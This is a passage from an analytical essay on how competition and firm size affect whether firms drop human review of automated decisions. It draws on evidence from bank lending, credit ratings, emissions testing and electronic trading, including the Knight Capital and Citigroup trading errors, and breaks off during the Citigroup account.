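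Cowan and Cowan (2006) analysed the whole 2005 survey, including its few larger banks, in *A Survey Based Assessment of Financial Institution Use of Credit Scoring*. They found no significant effect of a bank's assets on whether it used credit scores. Banks that held more of their assets as loans were more likely to use scores, and banks with many farm loans were less likely to. Twenty-six banks that did not use scores wrote that their loan officers judged credit at least as well as scoring did.

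The survey also asked banks that used credit scores why they had adopted them. Only 3% ranked competitive pressure first, and 78% said it was not important. The most common first choice, at 43%, was quantifying credit risk. This evidence against the competition claim is not very strong. Three-quarters of the banks also said that cutting costs was unimportant, which is hard to believe of a technology that saves so much staff time. The question was also only about adopting scores, so a bank could have started scoring to measure risk and later dropped its loan officers to keep up with a rival.

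### Refusals before approvals

Banks that say a person makes the decision may mean only that a person approves the loans. Berger and colleagues note that, in practice, all the supplementing banks had some rules for refusing applicants automatically, and all the auto decision banks let staff override the score in some cases. Automatic refusal was therefore normal at small banks too, and the surveys mostly measured which banks had automated more than refusals.

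A bank has good reason to automate refusals first. In the plumber example, a wrong approval costs the bank $8,000, while a wrong refusal costs it $1,000 in lost profit. If a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, checking an approval is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.3%, but checking a refusal is worthwhile only when that chance is above 2.5%.

The FDIC's 2022 survey found that 46% of large banks and 9% of small ones used a scoring model to automate approvals, refusals or both. Far fewer let the software approve a loan, as the table shows. The figures are shares of all banks in each size group, including those with no automation, and exclude credit cards.

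| Bank can automatically approve a loan of | Large banks | Small banks |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 28% | 2% |
| $250,000 | 11% | 1% |
| $1 million | 1% | 0% |

Among banks with automated underwriting, about four in ten large banks and roughly eight in ten small ones did not let the system approve even a $25,000 loan.

Whether banks used human review depended at least as much on the size of the loan as on the size of the bank. Nearly all banks, large and small, kept a person in the decision for $1 million loans. For a $25,000 application, 59% of large banks said credit bureau information mattered most, compared with 11% of small banks. For the largest loans, most banks in both groups said the borrower's financial position mattered most. Large banks have removed human review from their smallest loans, where an error costs them least relative to the cost of a review.

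At small banks, several people often review larger loans. Board members had to approve some small-business loans at 62% of small banks and 9% of large ones. A $1 million loan is a much larger share of a small bank's assets than of a large bank's, so it makes sense for more people to review it.

Automation made a limited difference to approval speed. Among large banks, 51% could approve a small, simple loan within one business day, compared with 29% of small banks. Within five business days, the shares were 81% and 76%. A small bank would lose customers over this difference only if they could not wait five business days.

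Comparing the 2022 figures with earlier surveys suggests that automation at small banks has barely changed. About 10% of community banks decided automatically in 2005, and 9% of small banks had any automated underwriting in 2022. For large banks, the share rose from 26% in 1998 to 46% in 2022. The comparison is loose because the definitions changed. A bank with $5 billion in assets counted as large in 1998 and as small in 2022, and only about half of the large banks that Berger, Frame and Miller studied had more than $10 billion. Even so, if fixed costs were the main obstacle, seventeen years of cheaper computing and readily available scores should have led many small banks to automate, so the soft-information explanation fits better.

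Small banks may soon have less reason to keep their loan officers. In 2022 few banks had tools that could read a business plan or summarise a conversation with a borrower. Language models can do both, which could let software weigh the soft information that loan officers now assess.

### What the loan officer adds

Comparisons between banks give some support to the soft-information explanation, which depends on loan officers knowing something useful. Among the large banks of the 1990s, rules banks rated their small loans as riskier than banks without scoring did, while discretion banks rated theirs as safer, according to Berger and Frame. The rules banks also expanded their lending most, so they may have saved more on staff than they lost to extra defaults (in the earlier notation, 0 < *e* < *c*).

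Among community banks, by contrast, Berger and colleagues found that those that automated lending decisions had very slightly fewer bad loans and did not lend more. Because the banks chose their own methods, either result could reflect other differences between banks that automated and those that didn't.

*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 140,000 car-loan applications to software or to human underwriters. The loans handled by software earned 10.2% more profit, and the advantage was larger for complex loans. This counts against exception handling, which sends complex cases to a person. But car-loan underwriters usually work from a file sent by a dealer and never meet the borrower. The experiment therefore shows that software can beat people at evaluating hard information, but not how it would compare with a banker who knows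 the borrower.

BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small firms, provides a test closer to that case. Its credit committees could approve an application, reject it or refer it to a regional manager, as NextBillion's *Scoring for Access* explains. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) randomly varied whether the committees received a credit score. Committees with scores got more done and involved managers less often. Just expecting a score also made them work harder. The scores removed part of the second layer of human review and improved the first. A survey limited to automatic decisions would not have recorded either change.

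### Small lenders with the same software

If size matters mainly because large firms can afford better systems, the gap between large and small firms should shrink when they all have the same system. Mortgage lending comes close to this. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the US government created to buy mortgages from lenders, both introduced automated underwriting systems in 1995. A lender enters the application, and the system indicates whether the company would buy the loan or whether a person should underwrite it. A lender with ten employees can use the same system as a national bank.

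The systems also change who bears the loss. Once Fannie Mae buys a mortgage, it carries most of the default risk, but the lender remains responsible for the accuracy of the data and may have to buy the loan back if the borrower's income was misstated. A small lender therefore has little reason to second-guess the system's assessment of the borrower but a strong reason to have someone check the payslips, so human review continues in a narrower role.

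Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, found that Freddie Mac's system predicted default more accurately than human underwriters and allowed lenders to approve more applicants. This suggests that relying on the system for standard mortgages added little to the cost of errors, or even reduced it. Public data on how often lenders overrule these systems are weakest for small lenders. Most American mortgage lenders must report which automated system they used and what result it gave, but banks and credit unions that make fewer than 500 mortgages a year are generally exempt.

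Berger and Frame describe a similar Wells Fargo programme for business loans, called "agent banking", in which community banks made loans according to Wells Fargo's scoring model, sold them to Wells Fargo and kept a fee. A survey might record these as automated decisions at a small bank, even though Wells Fargo designed the rule and took the risk.

Online lenders never had branch loan officers to remove. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019) found that lenders with a fully online application process handled mortgages about 20% faster than others, or around ten days, without higher default rates. These lenders' share of the American mortgage market grew from 2% in 2010 to 8% in 2016. Many still employed underwriters, so the results reflect automation of the process rather than the removal of human review.

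Such growth also makes it harder to tell whether size leads to automation or automation leads to size. If automation helps lenders win customers, some automated lenders will be large because they automated. A later survey would then find more automation at large firms, even if every automated lender had started small. The same question arises, on a smaller scale, with the larger loan portfolios that Frame and colleagues found at banks that used credit scoring.

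The most recent figures cover lenders that rent their software. Upstart runs a lending platform for more than 100 banks and credit unions, many of them small. In its quarterly results for 2025, it reported that over 90% of the loans on its platform needed no human involvement from Upstart. The figure counts only completed loans, so it excludes applicants who gave up when Upstart asked for documents. Most are personal loans, for which a small bank would have little soft information. Still, a credit union with no data scientists can now offer loans that no person reviews, which the FDIC's survey of business lending would not have captured.

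The Paycheck Protection Program, which began in April 2020 during the pandemic, briefly removed the main reason for American banks to lend carefully. Banks and other lenders made about $800 billion of loans to small firms under the program. The government guaranteed the loans in full, and a formula based on payroll set the maximum amount. Lenders had to process a very large number of applications but did not need to judge whether borrowers would repay.

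Under these conditions, some small lenders automated quickly. Cross River Bank, a New Jersey bank far below the FDIC's $10 billion threshold before the pandemic, made hundreds of thousands of the loans. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that small banks that automated during the programme then lent more to Black-owned firms, particularly in places with more racial prejudice. The human reviewers had apparently been biased as well as knowledgeable. The episode suggests that small banks will drop human review when they face no credit losses, although the rush of applications may also have pushed them to automate.

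In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) found signs of false applications concentrated at certain online lenders. These signs included businesses missing from official registers and several firms at one home address. A careful reviewer might have caught many of these cases, but the lender would have paid for the review and the government, which bore the losses, would have kept the savings.

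## What competition adds to the effect of size

The break-even condition for removing human review, N(c − e) > F, has no term for competition. A bank without competitors saves as much per decision by dismissing its loan officers as a bank with them, so if it maximizes profit, it will dismiss them at the same volume of decisions. Competition can lead firms to remove review sooner only if it changes one of these terms or adds a new one.

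Customers can add one. Let *g* be the profit per decision that a firm loses because review drives customers to a rival. The condition becomes

N(c + g − e) > F.

Suppose a review costs $20 and prevents $24 of errors, so a bank without rivals keeps its loan officers. Then an instant lender opens, and one applicant in fifty goes there to avoid the wait. If each would have brought the bank $300 of profit, the profit lost per decision, *g*, is $6. Review now costs the bank $26 per decision and still prevents $24 of errors. The arithmetic is the same if applicants leave because the officer is strict rather than slow.

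This kind of pressure can lead a large firm to drop human review while a small one keeps it. Dropping review gains the bank only $2 per decision, so if it also has to spend $200,000 a year on extra testing and monitoring, it needs 100,000 decisions a year to break even. A bank with Old Bank's 400,000 applications would dismiss its officers, while one with New Lender's 20,000 would keep them, even though both were losing the same fraction of applicants. That would support the claim that competition and size interact. But the result depends on the fixed cost, which a vendor may pay instead, and on customers of both banks being equally quick to leave.

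Lower prices have a less direct effect. If a rival cuts its interest rates, a bank saves no more than before by dismissing a loan officer, and a bank that was already maximising profit would have made that saving. Price cuts therefore mainly affect banks that kept unprofitable review out of caution or habit and can no longer afford it. Price cuts can also lower *e*, because part of the cost of an error is the future business that a wronged customer takes elsewhere, and thin margins make that business worth less. If $10 of the $24 is future profit, halving margins lowers *e* to $19, which is less than the cost of a review. However, thin margins also lower *g*, because the bank loses less when an impatient applicant leaves.

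A firm also ignores whatever harm it doesn't bear, as the pandemic lenders did when the government guaranteed their loans. Competition makes this worse when the harm falls on rivals. Suppose one insurer's software wrongly refuses claims, and people start to distrust all online insurance. An insurer with a twentieth of the market would bear only about a twentieth of the lost business, while a monopolist would bear all of it. If the harm falls only on customers or the public, the number of firms makes no difference, because even a monopolist ignores it.

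Competition can also protect review, because *g* can be negative. If one applicant in fifty chooses the bank because a person checks its decisions, *g* is −$6, and review pays as long as it prevents more than $14 of errors. Firms can compete on reliability in this way only if customers can tell a reviewed decision from an unreviewed one and care which they get.

### A model of firms that automate too much

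*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, models a case where the harm falls on rivals, who lose sales when laid-off workers have less to spend. *N* and *c* have different meanings in this model than in the lending examples. *N* is the number of firms, and *c* is the cost of having AI do a task.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | number of firms, all the same size | 7 |
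| *α* | share of its tasks that a firm automates | the firm chooses |
| *w* | wage for one task | 1 |
| *c* | cost of the same task done by AI | 0.30 |
| *s* | saving per automated task, w − c | 0.70 |
| *λ* | share of income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| *η* | share of lost wages that displaced workers recover elsewhere | 0.30 |
| *ℓ* | sales the industry loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.35 |
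| *k* | how quickly tasks become harder to automate | 1 |

If a task pays a worker $100 and AI can do it for $30, a firm that automates it saves $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost wage from other work or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. All the firms charge the same price and sell the same amount, so they share that loss equally. With seven firms, the one that automated keeps the $70 and bears $5 of the lost sales, while its six rivals bear the other $30.

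Firms start with the tasks that are easiest to automate. Once a firm has automated a share *α*, fitting AI to the next task costs *kα*, which is $35 when the share is 35% and $65 when it is 65%. The firm carries on until this cost has used up the saving, less its own part of the lost sales:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k.

With seven firms, that is 65% of tasks. If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss:

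α = (s − ℓ) / k,

or 35%. (Both formulas apply when the answer lies between 0 and 1.) The gap between the two rates is

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k.

The gap is zero for a monopolist, 17.5 percentage points with two firms, and 30 with seven. It approaches 35 points as the number of firms grows. Owners also lose from this gap. Compared with no automation, each of seven firms gains about $1.60 per task, averaged over all its tasks, when they all automate 65%. Each would gain about $6.10 if they all stopped at 35%.

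Rivals' choices do not appear in the formula for *α*. A firm would automate 65% of its tasks whether the other six automated everything or nothing, so no firm in the basic model automates for fear of losing customers to a faster rival. Firms do have that motive in an extension where AI produces more per task than a worker does, because a firm that automates more than its rivals takes some of their sales. All the firms try this, so market shares do not change, but each firm automates more than it otherwise would.

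An agreement to limit automation would not last, because each firm would gain by breaking it and its rivals could not see how much it had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, or $30 in the example.

The gap looks large because the example assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, and few people do. If the share were 5%, the gap with seven firms would be 3 points, not 30. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also spend less in other industries. That is true, but this part of the harm gives neither a dominant insurer nor a small one a reason to hold back, because neither bears the losses of restaurants and carmakers.

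The model concerns jobs, not review, so a firm in it could automate 65% of its tasks and still have people check every result, or automate very few and check none. Applying it to review would require identifying a loss that unreviewed decisions impose on the whole industry, such as the distrust of online insurance, and estimating its size.

### Firms of unequal size

Because its firms are identical, the model cannot say whether large ones automate more. A simple extension, which is not one of the paper's own results, lets them differ. Let *m* be a firm's share of its market, and suppose it bears the same share of the industry's lost sales. Its rate is then

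α = (s − mℓ) / k.

When firms are equal, *m* is 1/N and the formula reduces to the original. Two passages in the paper support the extension. In the first, a group of *M* firms acting together chooses the rate (s − Mℓ/N) / k, which is the rate the extended formula gives for a single firm with M/N of the market. In the second, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue without a formal proof that when firms sell differentiated products, the loss a firm ignores is proportional to the share of the market it doesn't have.

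With the same values as before, a firm with 40% of the market automates 56% of its tasks, and one with 2% automates 69%. The joint optimum is 35%, so competition adds 21 points at the large firm and 34 at the small one. On this route alone, competition pushes small firms harder, and the interaction claim is false.

Large firms may still automate more because they can spread their fixed costs over more tasks. The extension leaves this out by giving both firms the same saving per task. If the large firm saved $83.30 per task and the small firm saved $70, both would automate 69%. A cost advantage of about a fifth of the small firm's saving would therefore cancel the effect of market share, and a larger advantage would lead the large firm to automate more. A survey that found more automation at large firms would not show that competition had caused it, or even encouraged it.

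In this extension, *m* measures both a firm's size and how little competition it faces, and some empirical work has the same problem. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found carmakers cheat more on emissions when competition is fiercer. The study measured competition in two ways, by the number of similar models available to buyers and by the carmaker's market share. On the second measure, a small carmaker automatically counts as facing strong competition, so an effect of being small would look like an effect of competition.

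### Garages that pass more cars

Vehicle inspection shows more clearly how competition affects a check that customers would rather avoid. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore cannot compete on price, and most drivers want their cars to pass. A driver whose car passes may also bring the garage years of repair work.

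In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other test sites between 2007 and 2010. They counted each site's rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) and compared pass rates. Each extra rival raised a site's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.09 points after they adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Since 7% of cars failed, the smaller figure means that each extra rival led a site to pass about one in a hundred of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

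Garages in areas with more competition might pass more cars without cheating, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets indicators that take many miles of driving to return. The rules let cars from 2000 or earlier pass with two indicators unset but allowed newer cars only one, so hiding a fault this way was harder on newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Rivals also did not raise the pass rate at the 442 sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. The effect was close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

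This is good evidence that, at least in this market, competition weakens checks that customers dislike, but the effect is small. Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that garages wrongly pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. The average site had 1.6 rivals within two blocks, which at one car in a hundred per rival accounts for very little of that. The effect may be small partly because a garage with no rival within two blocks usually has one within a mile. The first nearby rival had about three times the effect of the average one.

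In each of these cases, the inspector stayed despite competition. The garage still connected the car to the machine and issued a certificate, but the test became a formality. Firms under pressure may likewise keep a checkpoint that law or custom requires but stop letting it change results. A study that counted checkpoints would miss this.

Bennett and colleagues compared new garages with established ones but did not test whether large garages responded differently from small ones. Each extra rival raised the pass rate about four times as much at new sites as at established ones (0.29 points against 0.07), and they conclude that entrants lead the race to the bottom. But new sites without nearby rivals were stricter than established ones by almost a full point. By these estimates, new sites became more lenient than established ones only with five or more nearby rivals, which about 6% of sites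 had. New garages may tend to be small, but a national chain's newest branch is also an entrant, so the comparison is weak evidence about size.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings and want high ones, while investors want accurate ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

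In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how the two older agencies responded. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with an average increase of 0.19 steps in the older agencies' ratings of firms, equivalent to moving about one firm in five up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine and the evidence was weaker.

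The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that accuracy costs an agency money now and brings profits later through reputation. A rival takes some of those later profits, so the agency has less reason to pay for accuracy. The same mechanism lowers *e* when margins shrink.

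Another possible explanation is that issuers shop around and publish only the ratings they like. Becker and Milbourn think this matters little for corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of those sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays.

A more serious objection is that Fitch may have grown in industries that were becoming safer, where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. However, HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) summarises a study of firms in many countries, which found that the global agencies inflate ratings more after they lose market power. The American result is therefore plausible but unsettled.

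Becker and Milbourn measured how two very large agencies responded to a growing rival. They had no small agencies for comparison, so their study doesn't test the effect of size. If their result holds, it supports the competition claim for large firms but doesn't show whether competition affects large and small firms differently.

### Where rivals make checks better

Competition has improved accuracy in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance company ratings by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market where a single agency, A.M. Best, had faced little competition. Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition also had good effects among analysts who advise investors on shares.

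Two differences from bond ratings may explain the result for analysts. Investors pay, if indirectly, for the analysts' advice they use, whereas bond issuers pay for their own ratings. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so their mistakes are discovered quickly, while a bond may not fall due for twenty years. Customers can punish an unreliable firm only if they know it is unreliable and can switch to another. Competition gives them other firms to switch to, as the economist Johannes Hörner argued in 2002, but it does not reveal which firms are unreliable.

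The effect of competition may also depend on how the rival behaves. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. DBRS appears to have been relatively lenient, so the larger agencies may have used strictness as a selling point against it, though they may also have been responding to regulators.

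Emissions testing and bond rating are close to the worst case for review under competition, because the customer is the one being examined and the firm bears little of the harm if it passes a customer it should have failed. A bank's borrowers also want approval, and a bank that approves loans instantly can win customers from a slower one. But the bank loses money when borrowers default, so it has more reason than an emissions-testing garage to resist that pressure.

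### Banks with less to lose

The longest-running argument about whether competition makes firms careless is about banks. The value of a bank's licence, called its charter value, is the profit the bank can expect if it stays in business. Suppose a bank can make a group of loans that add $10 million to its profit nine times out of ten and ruin it the tenth time. The expected gain is $9 million. If the charter is worth $200 million, the expected loss is $20 million and the bank should decline. If competition cuts the charter's value to $50 million, the expected loss falls to $5 million, which is less than the expected gain, so the bank profits on average by making the loans. Deposit insurance with a fixed premium strengthens the incentive to gamble, because the insurer repays the depositors and the bank pays no more for taking the risk.

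Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this reasoning to explain why American deposit insurance ran into trouble only in the 1980s, after half a century of apparent success. Keeley argued that growing competition reduced charter values, and that banks responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. The data in the 1988 working-paper version, which cover 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, fit this theory. But the sample includes no small banks, so it cannot show whether large banks reacted more than small ones.

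Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence "mixed" and showed that competition could, in theory, reduce bank risk. Keeley and those who followed him looked at how banks compete for deposits, but banks also compete for borrowers. That lowers interest rates on loans, which can make borrowers more careful.

For example, a shopkeeper borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. One has a 95% chance of returning $130, and the other has a 55% chance of returning $145. If the project fails, the shopkeeper pays nothing back. At 5% interest, the safe project leaves the shopkeeper with $23.75 on average and the risky one with $22. At 15%, the safe project leaves $14.25 and the risky one $16.50, so a bank with market power, which charges more, gets the riskier borrower.

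*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) tested this on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 countries between 1993 and 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* found that the theoretical result reverses again if banks can change which loans they make, because a bank whose borrowers have become safer may look for riskier ones. Lower rates also leave a bank with less income from good loans to cover its losses on bad ones.

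This dispute has little to do with firm size. The banks in the 2007 model are identical, and its main tests compare more and less concentrated markets rather than large and small banks. The outcome measures are also only distantly related to human review, since a bank can take more risk while its loan officers still read every file. The closest banking result on automation itself is that market concentration had no clear effect on how soon large banks adopted credit scoring. Still, the dispute is a reason not to assume that firms with thinner margins are necessarily less careful.

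### Competition and the oversight of AI

Two 2025 studies cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* come closer to current AI, but neither measures how large and small firms change their oversight when competition increases. The paper cites one of them, by Li, Huang and Shi, as evidence that competitive pressure speeds up AI adoption, but earlier describes it as a study of firms under public scrutiny over how they treat workers. The study found that these firms invest particularly in AI that automates work. Public scrutiny is a different pressure from competition, since even a firm with no rivals could face it.

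The other study does concern oversight. In it, Bastani and Cachon argue that paying people to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. A rough calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose careful review takes $20 of a reviewer's effort per case and catches 80% of errors, and the employer can reward only the errors that the reviewer finds. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, the reward must be at least $2,500 per error to make the effort worthwhile. If it is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the reward must be at least $25,000, and a reviewer who approves every case without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time.

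The pressure that comes from a firm's size would exist even at a monopoly. New rivals and better software have also tended to arrive together, because a new lender usually competes by using software that older banks can soon buy too. If banks cut human review in the years after a lender offering instant decisions opens, some may be responding to the lender and others to the software.

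## Trading: when rivals act faster than a person can check

Competition is a much stronger reason to remove human review in some kinds of share trading than in lending, though only at certain points in the process. A bank that keeps its loan officers may lose one applicant in fifty to a faster lender, but in these kinds of trading, a firm that waits for a person's approval loses all its profitable trades and is left with the unprofitable ones.

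### From a decision to a trade

Suppose a fund manager decides to sell 500,000 shares in a carmaker. A trader enters the order in an order management system, the software that records what the firm wants to buy and sell. Selling everything at once would push the price down, so an algorithm divides this "parent" order into small "child" orders and spreads them over the day. A common method, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), sells more shares when trading is heavier. A router picks an exchange for each child order, and the exchange matches it with a buyer.

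| Stage | What a person can still stop |
|---|---|
| The manager decides to sell | The idea, before any order exists |
| The trader enters the order | The whole order, if the size or price looks wrong |
| Software divides and routes the order | Any child orders it has not yet sent |
| The exchange matches a child order | Nothing, because matching takes a fraction of a second |
| The firm monitors its position | Further sales, but it has to buy back what it sold by mistake |

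If each child order is for 200 shares, the sale takes 2,500 orders. Approving them at 30 seconds each would take about 21 hours, and the American stock market is open for six and a half hours a day. The reviewer would also learn very little, because each child order follows mechanically from a parent order that a person has already approved. Even a firm without rivals would therefore let software handle this stage.

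### Why a slow price loses money

Speed matters most to market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell a share and earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose a share is worth $10.00. One market maker uses software to set its prices, and offers to buy at $9.99 and sell at $10.01. At a second firm, an employee takes three seconds to approve each new price. News could change the share's value during those seconds, so the second firm protects itself by offering to buy at $9.97 and sell at $10.03.

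While a share is worth $10.00, the faster firm sells it at $10.01 and the slower firm at $10.03, so every customer trades with the faster firm. Then good news raises the value to $10.05. The faster firm raises its selling price to $10.06 almost instantly, but the slower firm's price stays at $10.03 until an employee approves a new one. Traders buy from the slower firm in the meantime, and it loses two cents a share. It therefore attracts customers only when its price is out of date. It could match the faster firm's $10.01 to win some ordinary business, but it would then lose four cents a share whenever such news arrived.

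For the slower market maker, the profit lost to review (*g* in the earlier break-even condition) includes all its profit from ordinary trades plus its losses on outdated prices. An employee who caught an occasional pricing error would not save enough to offset this.

The time available to act has also shrunk far below human reaction time. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moved, traders could profit until the other caught up. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one barely changed, so firms had to keep getting faster to compete for the same money.

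This strongly supports the competition claim but not the interaction claim, because a market maker that offers a thousand shares and one that offers a million both lose two cents a share. Size matters because fast software and connections have a fixed cost, which may lead a small firm to give up market making rather than automate. A survey of the remaining market makers would then show software setting prices at all of them, but it would exclude the small firms that had left.

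### Who automated first

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the largest stock exchange, was late to automate. The Toronto Stock Exchange began matching some orders by computer in 1977. The NYSE had started sending orders to its trading floor electronically in 1976, but people on the floor still handled most of them in 2005. At the start of 2005, the NYSE had 79% of the trading in its listed shares and took about ten seconds to execute a small order, according to figures published in 2010 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator.

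The law had protected the NYSE's slow floor trading. If the floor showed the best price, other markets were not supposed to trade at a worse one, even though getting the better price meant waiting for a person. In 2005 the SEC adopted rules that protected a price only if traders could get it immediately and automatically. The NYSE automated most of its trading over the next two years. By October 2009 it executed small orders in 0.7 seconds, but its share of trading had fallen to 25%. The dominant exchange kept people in the process while the law protected it from faster rivals, and automated when that protection ended. This supports the claim that competitive pressure leads firms to remove human review, but is evidence against the claim that large firms do so first.

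Among trading firms, the answer depends on how one measures size. Virtu Financial, an electronic market maker, had only about 150 employees when it filed to go public in 2014, but it traded on more than 200 markets. Like New Lender, such firms mostly began with software and had few human approvals to remove. *MIT Technology Review* reported that Goldman Sachs, which had many such approvals, went from 600 traders on its New York share-trading desk in 2000 to two in 2017, with 200 engineers supporting the software that replaced them.

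The firms that led, then, were small in staff or capital, and large banks followed. But some of the leaders traded very large volumes. Knight Capital, a broker and market maker with far fewer employees than a big bank, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Volume is partly a result of automation, though, because a firm with faster software wins more trades.

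### Automatic limits in place of approvals

By 2010 some American brokers were letting customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Having a person approve each order would have removed the speed that customers were paying for. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which made brokers responsible for controlling the risks of this access but did not require them to restore human review.

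Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange needs controls that block erroneous orders before they reach the market. The controls must also block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. If a customer has a limit of $50 million and open orders worth $49 million, the software should reject a new order for $2 million. Both requirements also apply to the broker's own trading. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

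People therefore set the limits, approve software changes and shut a system down when it goes wrong, while orders within the limits go through automatically. The rule applies to brokers of every size, so it gives small firms as well as large ones a reason to move staff from approving orders to supervising systems.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight broke the market access rule about a year after it took effect. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Early reports put the loss at $440 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

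Knight had been updating the router so that it could take part in a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code originally stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and did not retest the old code. The update also reused the switch that had turned the old code on.

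When the market opened, customers' orders reached the eighth server and switched on the old code, which sent child orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. In 37 of the companies, the share price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

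Employees had several chances to stop the fault. Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. At 9:30 senior staff saw a large position building up. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not show the relevant limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, but had not connected the limit to the router. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

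Knight had people watching who could have shut the system down, but they acted much more slowly than the software. Assuming the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second. An automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If an employee had needed five minutes to notice the problem and act, the positions would have reached about $740 million.

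Human review would have worked better a few days earlier, when Knight was installing the new code in stages from 27 July. A second technician could have compared the eight servers without delaying any trades, but Knight had no written procedure that required this. The need to trade in milliseconds cannot explain the omission, although Knight may have felt some pressure to be ready when the NYSE programme started on 1 August.

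The penalty was $12 million, less than 3% of what the fault had already cost Knight. The case was the first brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight was large by volume, so its software could make millions of mistakes in an hour, but it lacked a large bank's capital to absorb the losses. Within a year of the fault, it had merged with GETCO, another electronic trading firm.

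### Citigroup, May 2022

Software did most of the checking when a trader at Citigroup's London trading subsidiary mistyped an order on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the box for the number of units. The order management system created a basket of 349 companies' shares worth $444 billion.

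A window then showed the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, and these stopped $248 billion of the basket. The trader dismissed all the others. A second window showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading system blocked another seven orders and sent the remaining $189 billion to a VWAP algorithm.

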